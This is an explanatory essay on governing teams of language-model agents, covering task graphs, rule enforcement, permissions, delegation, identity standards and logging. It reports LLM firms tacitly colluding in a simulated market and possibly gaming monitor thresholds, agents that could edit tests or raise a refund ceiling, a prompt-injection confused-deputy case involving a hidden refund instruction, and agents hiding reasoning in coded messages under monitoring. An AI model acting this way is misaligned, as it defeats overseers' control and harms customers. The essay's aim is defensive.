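The original MetaGPT performed poorly when researchers reran it with newer models. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) used its first public code as a baseline for their own system, LATTE. In LATTE, a lead agent and four workers share a task graph, which shows who has each subtask and which subtasks must finish first. Workers can claim tasks and add new ones as they discover them. The lead can reassign stalled work, order a check or mark a task as finished.

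The researchers compared five team designs on analysing an unfamiliar dataset, repairing a faulty program and extending a software library. They ran each design ten times per task with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for a total of 300 trials. LATTE's accuracy was 79.7% and MetaGPT's was 33.9%. Teams in which a leader directed workers by message reached 70.1%. Teams without a leader reached 73.9%, and the difference between them and LATTE could be due to chance. Successful MetaGPT runs took 11.5 minutes on average, compared with 3.5 for LATTE.

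MetaGPT scored low partly because it fit the tests poorly. Its agents put files where the architect agent had planned them instead of where the tasks required them. Its accuracy was 75% on data analysis but only 6% on the library, where agents had to extend existing files. Mieczkowski and colleagues also designed the tasks and the winning system.

A version of LATTE with a frozen graph is a better test of fixed planning. It reached 57.6%. Its agents could not add or reassign tasks after work began, and the lead could not order extra checks. Freezing the graph lowered accuracy on the repair task from 100% to 44%. On the library task, where the required functions were known from the start, both versions scored 40%. A fixed procedure may therefore have little effect on accuracy when the work is predictable, but lower it considerably when agents have to find out what the work is.

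Some of these design choices remain in LATTE and Anthropic's agent teams feature. Both use a shared task list for part of what MetaGPT's message pool did. LATTE's agents still run code and tests before finishing, and its teams have a limit of 40 rounds. Anthropic's feature uses permission prompts to ask a person at chosen moments, as AutoGen did.

Neither system requires the five job titles, the fixed sequence from requirements to testing, or the accompanying documents. Unlike CAMEL and ChatDev, they also don't confine agents to conversations in pairs. The older designs are now used mainly for research, as in the two studies that reused MetaGPT.

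This change has mixed consequences for governance. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that the task graph lets people audit how a team coordinates, because it records which agent took each task, when the lead reassigned it and whether the lead ordered a check. MetaGPT's documents recorded more about the product. For the refund service, a task graph might show that a worker completed "handle slow payments" without showing what the refund limit was or how the reference numbers worked. If the shop wants to inspect a requirements document and a design, it now has to ask for them. Checking has also become more selective. In LATTE, the lead agent decides whether a finished task needs a check, and it ordered a check in 19% of trials.

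## How firmly a design choice binds

LATTE's lead agent can skip a check, but MetaGPT's agents cannot start without their required documents. About twenty years ago, researchers designing online markets for software agents named these two kinds of rule and identified the drawbacks of each.

### Preventing a violation or responding to it

The researchers called such markets electronic institutions. Agents with different owners entered them to trade, and the operator couldn't see or change how an agent made its decisions. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that runs these institutions without letting agents contact each other directly. A filter program attached to each agent forwards a message only if the rules allow it at that point. In an auction, for example, the rules can let buyers accept only the lowest offer after a round closes, and the filter blocks any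 attempt to accept another.

Three years later, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum called this regimentation in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, using a term from earlier work by Jones and Sergot. Regimentation makes it impossible to break a rule. The alternative is enforcement, where agents can break the rule but the institution looks for violations and responds to them. A chess program that refuses illegal moves regiments the rules of chess. At a tournament, a player can physically move a rook diagonally, so a referee has to notice and order the player to take the move back.

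Enforcing a rule requires more rules. In an example based on Spain's transplant organisation, one rule forbids using racial data to allocate organs, another tells inspectors to make random checks every two months, and a third requires a fine for any hospital that breaks the first. But inspectors can skip a check or forget a fine, so their duties need enforcing too. Grossi and colleagues express the implementation of a set of rules S as Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)), which means that a designer sets aside the rules that software makes unbreakable and adds checks and reactions for the rest. These additions are also rules, so the designer has to repeat the step for them. The process ends only when software makes the remaining rules unbreakable or nobody punishes their violation.

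Grossi and colleagues thought one level of enforcement would be enough for software, because designers would program reliable enforcers. They warned in a footnote that this assumption could become obsolete if institutions delegated enforcement to outside agents. Agent teams now do something similar when they use a tester agent that runs on a language model. That agent can miss a violation, so something has to check it as well.

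Regimenting everything would avoid this problem but create others. A postal service could prevent disputes about damaged parcels by making couriers wait while customers open them, but deliveries would take much longer. Regimentation would also prevent useful violations. If the shop's software blocked releases without the staff engineer's approval, nobody could fix a payment fault while that engineer was asleep. Grossi and colleagues expected most institutions to regiment a few rules and enforce the others.

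*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) extended AMELI so that it could detect and punish violations as well as block messages. It specifies each rule together with the condition that counts as a violation, a way to detect it, a sanction for the agent and repairs for the system. Repairs are easy to overlook, but they are needed because punishing an agent doesn't recover the money if, for example, the refund service pays a customer twice.

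### Six constraints in order of strength

The distinction helps rank the constraints that designers put on agent teams. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, based on how easily a misbehaving agent could get past each one.

| Constraint | What enforces it | Who can remove it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt | The model's tendency to follow instructions | Anyone who can edit the prompt; other text the agent reads may also override it | Often only when harm occurs |
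| Role | The prompt, unless software also limits the role's tools | The developer | One agent does another's job, such as approving its own code |
| Sanction after the fact | A monitor that finds violations and a penalty that changes the agent's behaviour | Whoever runs the monitor or sets the penalties | A record of harm already done, or no record if the monitor missed it |
| Checked message format | Software that rejects incomplete or malformed handoffs | The developer who maintains the form | Work stops if a field is empty, but a wrong value in the right format passes |
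| Runtime check outside the model | Software that compares each attempted action with a rule | Anyone who can edit the rule or send actions by another route | A faulty rule blocks good work or lets bad work through |
| Permission | The system that holds the resource, such as the payment company's | The account's administrator | Too broad a permission gives no sign until an agent misuses it |

A checked format reliably stops an incomplete form, but it ranks below a runtime check because it tests little of the form's content. A permission ranks highest because the software has no complicated rule to apply. But a permission that can stop an agent from making payments may be unable to distinguish a $40 refund from a $400 one. The ranking assumes that someone has configured each constraint correctly.

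Sanctions are the hardest to rank by how firmly they bind. Grossi and colleagues doubted that they would reliably deter software, because an agent that can reason about rules may treat a fine as just another cost, and warnings work on people partly through a moral sense that designers can't assume agents have.

### Written bans and sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared sanctions with a written ban by simulating a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly choose how much to produce of two products. The price of a product is P = α − Q/β, where Q is the firms' combined output. With α = 100 and β = 2, the values from the earlier study they set out to replicate, 40 units sell for 80 each and 100 units for 50. They prompted each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents can't exchange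 messages, but they see up to 30 rounds of past prices, outputs and profits, and they keep notes.

The firms can compete in both products, or each can take one and leave the other to its rival. The researchers treat the second pattern as collusion, even if the agents never agreed to it, because each firm then has a near-monopoly on its product.

They compared three conditions:

- Agents had no rule against collusion.
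- A fixed notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions.
- A program without a language model watched the market for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspensions. The rules were public, and each agent's prompt showed both firms' current status and how to recover good standing.

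The design of the sanctions is based on the condition pS ≥ Δπ. Here p is the chance that the monitor catches collusion and triggers a sanction, S is the expected cost of that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $500 and the monitor catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $1,000.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three markets paired a model with itself and three paired two different models. Each of the six pairs had 15 runs per condition, which made 90 runs per condition and 270 in total.

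The researchers measured concentration by adding the squares of the two firms' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. They measured specialisation by how unevenly a firm divided its output between the products. They compared both figures with a benchmark in which each firm makes its best choice given the other's output, and combined the results into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

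| Result | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above benchmark, more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

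The written ban made little difference on average, and its effect depended on the model. It lowered the mean level from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Monitoring and sanctions lowered the level for all six pairs.

But the sanctions didn't prevent collusion the way regimentation would. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. In a real market, customers could already have overpaid by then.

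The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Agents in the third condition received an updated notice every round, with instructions to diversify across products and a count of their progress. The written ban never changed and gave no feedback. A condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The monitor also tracked concentration and specialisation, which the researchers used to judge success, so agents could have learned to satisfy those measures while restricting competition in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a market of two firms leaves out contracts, new competitors and much else.

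The fines probably influenced these agents because their prompts made profit the goal. The engineer agent in the refund team has no profits to lose. The shop could deduct points from a score instead, but it would first need evidence that the score changes what the agent does.

### How much hard limits achieve alone

A filter that rejects a proposal before it takes effect is closer to regimentation. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) compares such a filter with a more elaborate method. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, proposed campaigns to persuade a network of 80 simulated agents to cooperate. The agents were equations, each more likely to cooperate as its exposure to the campaigns grew. The researchers added proposals that deliberately broke the rules, and software chose one of six candidate proposals every ten steps.

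Without constraints, the software chose whichever campaign was expected to produce the most cooperation, which was always one based on fear. With hard constraints alone, it rejected campaigns that used fear, made exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceeded a limit on intensity, then chose the most intense of those left. The full method applied the same constraints, weighed cooperation against the risk of manipulation, and weakened the effect of the campaign it chose.

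The composite score multiplies four measures: the share of agents cooperating, their autonomy, their freedom from misleading influence, and how evenly the campaigns affected well-connected and less connected agents. A low value on any one measure therefore lowers the whole score.

| Method | Cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.873 × 0.867 × 0.959 × 0.888 | 0.645 |
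| Hard constraints alone | 0.802 × 0.960 × 0.988 × 0.964 | 0.733 |
| Full method | 0.770 × 0.985 × 0.995 × 0.982 | 0.741 |

Hard constraints alone achieved about 92% of the full method's improvement (0.088 of 0.096). The remaining 0.008 is much smaller than the variation within a single run, where each score had a standard deviation of more than 0.04. When de Curtò and de Zarzà repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the scores were 0.737 and 0.726, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 22% of the time. These figures don't establish their conclusion that hard constraints alone are insufficient.

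The measure of autonomy also favours the full method. It equals 1 minus 0.18 times the agents' average exposure, weighted by their susceptibility, and the full method directly cuts exposure by 30%, so some of its advantage is built into the formula. The hard constraints were also simpler in practice than they looked. In the main run with the full method, the filter rejected 23 of 60 candidates, and the numerical limit on intensity alone would have rejected all 23.

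### Where to put the checks

A designer who chooses checks over instructions still has to decide where the checks run. In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee (2025) compared a central coordinator, checks within each agent, and a hybrid of the two. Their agents retrieved information and worked together to answer open-ended questions. Checks within each agent made the reasoning easier to follow but took longer because they added steps and retries. The central and hybrid designs gave answers of similar quality more efficiently.

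Question answering is a lenient test because a wrong answer doesn't pay out any money. For the refund service, a central check at the point of payment would cover every refund, whichever agent caused the error, but it would reveal little about where the error began. Checks at each handoff could find the error earlier, but the shop would have more rules to maintain. It might use both, with a few firm limits on payments and lighter checks between agents.

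### Contract checks outside the model

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) places software between a seller's agent and the buyer. The software can approve, revise or block a proposed action, or pass it to a higher authority. For example, if the lowest acceptable price is $90 and the agent offers $85, the software changes the offer to $90.

The researchers tested it on 50 simulated buyers who lied about hardship, fished for bank details, tried to trigger unauthorised refunds or otherwise made trouble. With GPT-5.4 and no controls, 88% of negotiations included an unsafe action, and only 12% ended in a deal that followed the rules. With the control layer, the figures were 0% and 96%. A separate set of runs compared simpler controls:

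| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% | 3.08 |
| Policy written in the prompt | 98% | 2% | 3.04 |
| Minimum-price check | 42% | 50% | 3.32 |
| Monitor that only blocks | 0% | 62% | 8.42 |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% | 3.08 |

As in the simulated market, the written policy didn't help. Blocking stopped every violation the researchers measured, but it made negotiations much longer and left 38% of them without a deal. Revising the offer recovered most of those deals. It cut the average negotiation time from 38.75 to 18.51 seconds with GPT-5.4 but raised it from 65.52 to 69.43 seconds with Qwen-3.5.

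A violation meant breaking the kind of rule that the layer enforced, so zero violations is less impressive than it looks. Shi and colleagues warn that a buyer who worked out the revision rule could push every price down to the minimum, though they did not test this. They also warn that indirect wording might evade some checks.

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) reports a demonstration of a commercial product of the same name from Elina's own company. The product compares each handoff between agents with a written contract, without using a language model. In the demonstration, one agent applied a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. A format check would have accepted the handoff because the form was complete and the arithmetic correct, but Maat stopped it before the next agent issued the invoice.

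The main test covered six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, with 522 trials and planted errors. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six. Elina then found that some of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success, and read all 94 stops by hand. Of these, 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work. In the hospital workflow, 17 of 22 stops were false alarms.

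Faulty rules caused them. Twenty-two occurred because the software kept a stricter setting from earlier trials and then failed to recognise information about sources that the agents had supplied. Eight occurred because it treated a valid empty answer, such as no allergies for a patient, as missing information. Elina has since corrected the faults and checked the corrections against saved outputs, but not in new live runs.

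Teams with Maat did worse than teams without it in four of the six workflows, if every stop that couldn't be traced to a real error in the scoring counts as failed work. One of the four was software development, the workflow closest to the refund team's. Even when Elina left those stops out, the software development score rose by only 0.8%, perhaps because agents kept returning to the original specification and corrected errors themselves. Stopping early saved money on model calls, but in the first version's figures for two workflows, much of the saving came from abandoning correct work.

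A check without a language model gives the same result for the same input, even when its rule is wrong. This makes faults easier to reproduce and fix, but the shop still has to test its rules as carefully as its agents.

### Three ways to write a refund ceiling

Suppose the shop wants a person to approve any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $50. It could put this rule in the engineer agent's prompt. The agent would probably try to comply, but it might write code that compares each refund with $50 instead of adding up the refunds for an order. A customer who returned two $40 shirts from the same order would then receive $80 automatically. If the tester agent read the rule the same way, the tests would pass, and the shop might discover the mistake only in its accounts.

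The shop could instead make the ceiling a required field in the requirements form. An empty field would stop the work immediately, and the form would preserve the figure for an investigator. But if the product manager agent entered 500, the software would accept it as a valid number. A contract check like Maat's could compare the entry with the figure the head of payments approved. The engineer agent could still misread a correct figure when writing the code, since the field doesn't control what the service pays.

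A runtime check would sit between the refund service and the payment company. It would add up the refunds for each order and, if a request took the total above $50, send that request to a member of staff. This would work whatever code the engineer agent had written, as long as the service had no other route to the payment company.

Whether the check would catch the double refund depends on which payments it counts and how large the refund is. Suppose a customer is owed $30, and a slow answer from the payment company triggers a second attempt that would bring the total to $60, over the ceiling. The check stops the second payment only if it counts the first while still waiting for an answer. If it counts only confirmed payments, the total is still $30 and the second payment goes through. Either way, the check would miss a $20 refund paid twice, because $40 is under the ceiling. Preventing that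 would take another rule, such as limiting refunds to what the customer paid for the returned items.

The check would also delay honest customers, such as someone owed $60 for a jacket. Elina advises first running new rules in a mode that records violations without stopping work. The shop could then estimate how many honest customers the check would delay, but the rules would give no protection in the meantime.

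The check's strength also depends on where the shop keeps it. If it is in the code repository that the engineer agent edits, the agent could raise the ceiling while trying to fix a failed refund, and the check would bind little better than the instruction. The shop therefore has to keep the check and its settings where the engineer agent can't change them. The head of payments could still raise the ceiling to $5,000 without telling anyone outside the shop.

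## Giving agents identities, limited authority and a way to be stopped

Keeping the refund ceiling out of the engineer agent's reach works only if software can tell which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. The frameworks of 2023 mostly told agents apart by role, but a role name doesn't show which running copy acted, who is responsible for it or how much authority it has. The AutoGen paper said that accountability and tracing still needed work, and the MetaGPT paper listed interrupting an individual agent as a challenge. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that frameworks such as AutoGen and CAMEL concentrated on making agents capable and usually left governance rules to each application's code. Their employer, SuperAgentX AI, has an interest in that argument, since the paper proposes its own policy software as the remedy.

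Newer frameworks have closed only part of the gap. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare five, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Some have permission settings or can pause for approval, but none reduces an agent's authority when it hands over work.

### An identity for each running agent

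An agent needs a credential that proves its identifier belongs to it, as well as the lasting identifier and named owner recorded in the inventory. Many organisations provide none of the three. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards institute, describes people sharing their own logins with agents, which makes an agent's actions look like the person's. Others give agents an API key, a long password used by software, which works for anyone who copies it.

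NIST recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which should expire quickly if the agent is short-lived. Some standards also require an agent to prove that it holds a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token (the piece of data that grants access) can't use it.

Reid and colleagues point out that when an agent works for several people, its identifier won't show who authorised an action unless the system records that person for each task. If the engineer agent takes requests from both the lead developer and the head of payments, for example, its log needs to show who made each request.

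### Passing on part of an agent's authority

Suppose the engineer agent starts a helper to tidy the refund service's test database. Safe delegation would go through four steps:

1. The lead developer allows the engineer agent to read the code, write code and change the test database for two hours.
2. The engineer agent asks for a helper that can change the order records for 15 minutes. Software compares the request with the engineer agent's own authority and grants only what appears in both.
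3. Whenever the helper attempts a privileged action, such as deleting records, software checks that it still has permission.
4. The helper's credential expires after 15 minutes. If the lead developer withdraws permission sooner, the system interrupts the helper in the middle of its task.

If the engineer agent has authority A and requests authority R for the helper, the helper receives R ∩ A, which can never exceed A. Darapaneni and colleagues apply this rule separately to the data an agent can read, the conclusions it may draw about people, the tools it can use and the actions it can take.

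The rule prevents authority from growing when it is delegated, but the engineer agent can still request everything it holds for the helper, and the helper will get it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft, therefore recommends limiting each grant to the minimum the task needs, so someone has to work out what that minimum is.

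The repeated checks in step 3 would have helped the buying agent that read its spending limit only once and then exceeded the corrected figure. Withdrawing permission can still take time to have an effect, because some services accept any signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. With such a service, a helper holding a 15-minute token could continue for up to 15 minutes after the lead developer withdrew permission.

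Darapaneni and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate how much narrowing could matter. They assume that 8% of handoffs request more authority than the sender holds. If nothing stops those requests, the chance of an unauthorised action after k handoffs is 1 − 0.92ᵏ, which is 8% after one handoff and 49% after eight. If software refuses 95% of the excessive requests, the chance after eight handoffs falls to 3.2%, which is lower than the chance after one handoff without narrowing. A final check that catches 90% of the remainder lowers the 3.2% to 0.3%.

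The calculation treats each handoff as independent, although an attacker who controls the original input could affect them all. Narrowing permissions also doesn't prevent agents from gradually misreading the goal while staying within those permissions. In the same model, that happens in 34% of tasks with eight handoffs.

### When an agent borrows another's permission

An agent that lacks permission to do something can sometimes get it done by asking an agent that has permission. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a deputy who misuses real authority on someone else's behalf.

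Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of three agents handling complaints for an Indian state revenue department. A citizen's complaint includes a scanned attachment with a hidden instruction to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The intake agent repeats the instruction in its summary. The department agent can't pay refunds, but it treats the summary as part of the file and asks the action agent to pay. The action agent can comply because it is allowed to pay refunds of up to 5,000 rupees.

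Reid and colleagues say that language models are particularly prone to comply because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. A message from another agent is also a prompt. This explanation is plausible, but they give no measurement of how often models comply. They also describe a variant in which the agent that lacks permission starts a new agent that has it.

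The check has to use the authority granted for this particular task, because the action agent can normally pay refunds and would pass a check of its usual permissions. In Darapaneni and colleagues' corrected version, the department agent has no payment right to pass on, so the action agent receives only the right to update the file. The system also records that the instruction came from retrieved content.

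The corrected version would also block deserved refunds, since no agent earlier in the chain can pass on the right to pay them. An official would have to grant that right directly for each deserved refund. This is safer, but the agents would save the office less work.

### Who may merge and deploy the refund service

The refund team needs a similar arrangement because its project manager agent isn't allowed to write code and so can't pass that permission to the engineer agent. Each of the five agents should therefore get its permissions from the staff member responsible for it, and the agents should pass only work to each other. The narrowing rule applies when one of them starts a helper.

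The table shows one way to divide the permissions. A branch is a separate copy of the code for trying out changes. Merging adds those changes to the main version, and deploying puts that version on the live site.

| Who | Read code | Write to a branch | Run tests | Merge | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager, architect and project manager agents | No | No | No | No | No |
| Engineer agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
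| Tester agent | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Staff engineer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release software | Approved version only | No | No | No | Yes |

The tester agent keeps its tests where the engineer agent can't edit them. Otherwise the engineer agent could make a failing test pass by changing the test.

No agent should both write a release and approve it, because approval would then add little. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. If the staff engineer catches 8 of them, two reach customers. If the engineer agent approves its own work, nearly all 10 might reach customers, because it may well overlook the same mistakes it made when writing. Separating the roles also helps against attacks. Hidden instructions in the log of failed refunds might influence what the engineer agent writes, but the staff engineer would still have to approve the change.

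Some gaps wouldn't show in the table. The engineer agent could approve its own work through a helper with the right to merge, so the separation has to cover an agent and every helper it can start. The engineer agent could also change the code after the staff engineer has approved it, so an approval should apply to one exact version. A person who receives too many requests may approve them without reading them. NIST compares this to attackers who send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. The shop should save the staff engineer's attention for merging and let software decide routine requests.

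### Stopping an agent and its helpers

If the lead developer stops the engineer agent, its helpers may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal to every agent it started. Those agents would have to pass it on to any helpers of their own.

The stop signal may never arrive if the orchestrator has crashed. A time limit is a second safeguard, as long as the helper can't renew it. The software has to end the helper's process as well as its access, because a helper with an expired credential can't change the database but may keep running up costs.

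Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on the number of agents, their requests to other services and the resources they use. The cap on agents has to apply to the whole platform. If each agent may start two helpers, the engineer agent's two can start four more, and after five rounds there are 62 helpers (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), although no agent has exceeded its own limit.

Stopping agents doesn't undo what they have already done. Darapaneni and colleagues want every reversible tool to have an action that undoes its effect, and a person to review irreversible actions before agents take them. They count payments as irreversible because even if a shop recovers a refund it has paid, the customer has still received it.

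### Six invariants and who can meet them

Darapaneni and colleagues group these requirements into six invariants, or conditions that should hold whenever a governed agent system runs. The table separates what software can do from what people or other organisations must provide.

| Invariant | What a framework's design can do | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| A model's output, an agent's decision and an action are separate events, each with its own control | Put checks between the model's text and the tools | A judgement about which decisions need a person |
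| Each agent has a verifiable identity and no more authority than its delegator | Issue identifiers and narrow each grant | A named owner, the original grant, and an issuer that other companies trust |
| Every action passes a check of the acting agent's authority | Put a check in front of every tool | Refusal by outside systems, such as the payment company's, of requests that avoid the check |
| Every handoff narrows authority, preserves the content and leaves a record | Compare the permissions and write the record | Someone independent who can confirm that nobody altered the record |
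| Messages and memories carry their origin | Attach labels and keep them through summaries | Honest labels on material from outside |
| Every loop has a budget and a breaker that stops it | Count steps, time and spending, then halt | A decision about the limits and about who may restart the agent |

Within one company, a framework could largely implement all six controls. The budget and breaker depend least on anything outside the framework, since software can count and halt by itself once someone has set the limits. Identity depends most on outsiders, because another company has no reason to trust an identifier the shop created itself. None of the six obliges the shop to keep them switched on.

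The system can also fail even when every agent satisfies the invariants. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two purchasing agents that each stay within their own limit but together spend more than the company authorised. Preventing this requires a limit on their combined spending. The researchers derived the invariants by analysing threats and imagined cases, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm they would prevent in live use.

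### What the two main protocols carry

Agents from different companies also need a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, connects agents to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, connects agents to one another.

MCP uses OAuth to grant access. OAuth is an established standard that lets software use a limited token instead of someone's password, so the server that runs a tool can refuse an agent without a suitable token. MCP also lets the server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that such a request could be used to obtain passwords, and MCP's documentation advises against asking for sensitive information this way.

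In A2A, each agent has an Agent Card that lists its skills and address. Agents prove who they are through standard web authentication, such as OAuth or API keys. Each task has a status, such as submitted, working or completed, and a company could require approval before the status changes.

According to Darapaneni and colleagues, neither protocol lets a tool or agent prove that it does only what its description lists, and neither carries the original limits on authority from one agent to the next. Suppose the engineer agent uses A2A to ask another company's agent to test the refund code, and that agent then uses a database tool through MCP. The tool's server can check the second agent's token, but neither protocol gives it a way to see that the shop allowed access only to test data. The shop would have to add that limit to its request and rely on the other company to respect it. The paper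 covers MCP's access rules only through a June 2025 revision, so later versions may have narrowed this gap.

### Official work on agent identity

NIST is trying to adapt existing standards before writing new ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, proposes a project to demonstrate how those standards could work for agents. The project would use commercially available technology and produce a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One of the concept paper's questions is whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. A company could do both by keeping a permanent identifier for its records and issuing a new credential for each task.

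The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on November 10. The entry still described the demonstration as planned. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designers in October.

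NIST considers several existing standards ready for use inside companies, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities. Transaction Tokens, one of several standards still in development, is meant to carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them at each step, which could fill part of the gap in MCP and A2A. Governments also have trouble identifying their own agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

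Customers' agents are harder to identify than a company's own, because the company doesn't issue their credentials. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

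## Overseeing communication between agents

Credentials and permissions limit what each agent may do, but they don't control what agents tell one another. Every agent in the refund team could stay within its permissions while a wrong assumption in the requirements reached the live site. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of multi-agent system failures came from miscoordination, such as agents withholding information or not asking for clarification. To catch such failures, the shop has to decide which channels its agents may use, standardize the format of handoffs, and record each message and how the receiving agent understood it. It also has to choose what people read and give those people the power to stop the work.

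### Deciding which channels exist

Once an inventory shows which channels the agents have, the shop has to decide which ones they need. The refund team needs its five planned handoffs and the code repository, and perhaps the shared memory file. Closing the other 15 direct links leaves fewer messages to review. But the engineer agent may have a good reason to ask the architect agent a question, and without a permitted route it may guess the answer. A short question form, copied to the log, would provide that route.

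Software can then compare the traffic with the approved list. Reid and colleagues recommend a graph that shows overseers how information flows between agents. If the project manager agent started reading the engineer agent's scratch file, the graph would show an unapproved link, and someone could investigate before other agents came to rely on the file.

### What a format check catches

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a structured handoff, the fields for both details would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and have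 the chatbot ask the contractor.

The check works because software can recognise an empty field without understanding travel. Because it only tests whether the field is filled, it would also accept "business" if the chatbot had guessed instead of asking. The table applies this to the refund team.

| Fault | Does a format check catch it? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit is missing | Yes | |
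| The limit reads "small amounts" | Yes, if the field accepts only numbers | |
| The limit is $500 instead of $50 | Only if the form also sets a permitted range | Comparison with the figure the head of payments approved |
| The limit is correct, but the architect agent applies it to each payment instead of each order | No | A record of how the architect agent understood the form |
| New reference numbers and automatic retries together cause double refunds | No, because each handoff is valid | A person or test that looks at the whole feature |
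| An agent leaves a false note in the shared memory file | No, because the note is not a handoff | A record of changes to shared files |

For each important value, the form could also require a source, such as "head of payments" or "agent's assumption". Reviewers could then go straight to the assumptions. An agent might still name a false source, so software should check the source for a few values, including the refund limit.

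### Recording messages and how agents understood them

A message log records what the architect agent received, but not how it interpreted it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend interpretation logging, which also records what each agent inferred. Before starting the design, the architect agent might write, "Refunds of up to $50 per payment need no approval." The head of payments, who meant $50 per order, could correct this in a minute. Without that entry, an investigator would have to work out the misunderstanding from the code.

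The log should also record the agents' actions, the intermediate versions of their work and changes to shared files. Reid and colleagues suggest that each handoff include a short summary listing the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose, so that overseers don't have to decode the full contents.

An agent's stated interpretation is useful evidence, but it may be wrong. Models also write a chain of thought, text they produce while working through a task, but it doesn't always match what they go on to do. Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. They warn that monitoring can lead agents to use coded messages that people can't read, and advise developers not to use monitors' scores when training the agents.

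Whether people can read an agent's reasoning also depends on the company that builds the model. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts feared a more efficient design in OpenAI's Astra model would make models harder to control. OpenAI said it had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. The shop can require readable forms from its agents, but it has no say in such decisions.

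### Limiting what the record exposes

A complete log also contains customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints. If a customer writes that the trousers they are returning no longer fit after an operation, this medical detail could reach every agent, the log and the people who review it. Instructions to be discreet offer weak protection. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

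Recording fewer messages would reduce the exposure, but the shop can't tell in advance which messages an investigation will need. The retry rule behind the double refunds probably looked routine when the engineer agent wrote it. A better compromise is to record every message but include less personal data. Reid and colleagues describe a method in which agents handle placeholders, such as "customer 17", and trusted software inserts the real value only where it is allowed to appear. Because the log also holds placeholders, an investigator could trace a double refund from the order number, amounts and times without learning who the customer was.

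Placeholders can hide some faults, such as the service confusing two customers with the same name. The shop could keep the real values separately and open them only for a named incident, with a second person's approval. Free text is harder to protect because software may not recognise the sentence about the operation as sensitive. The shop also has to decide when to delete the contents. Deleting them early protects customers, but the shop may then be unable to investigate faults discovered later.

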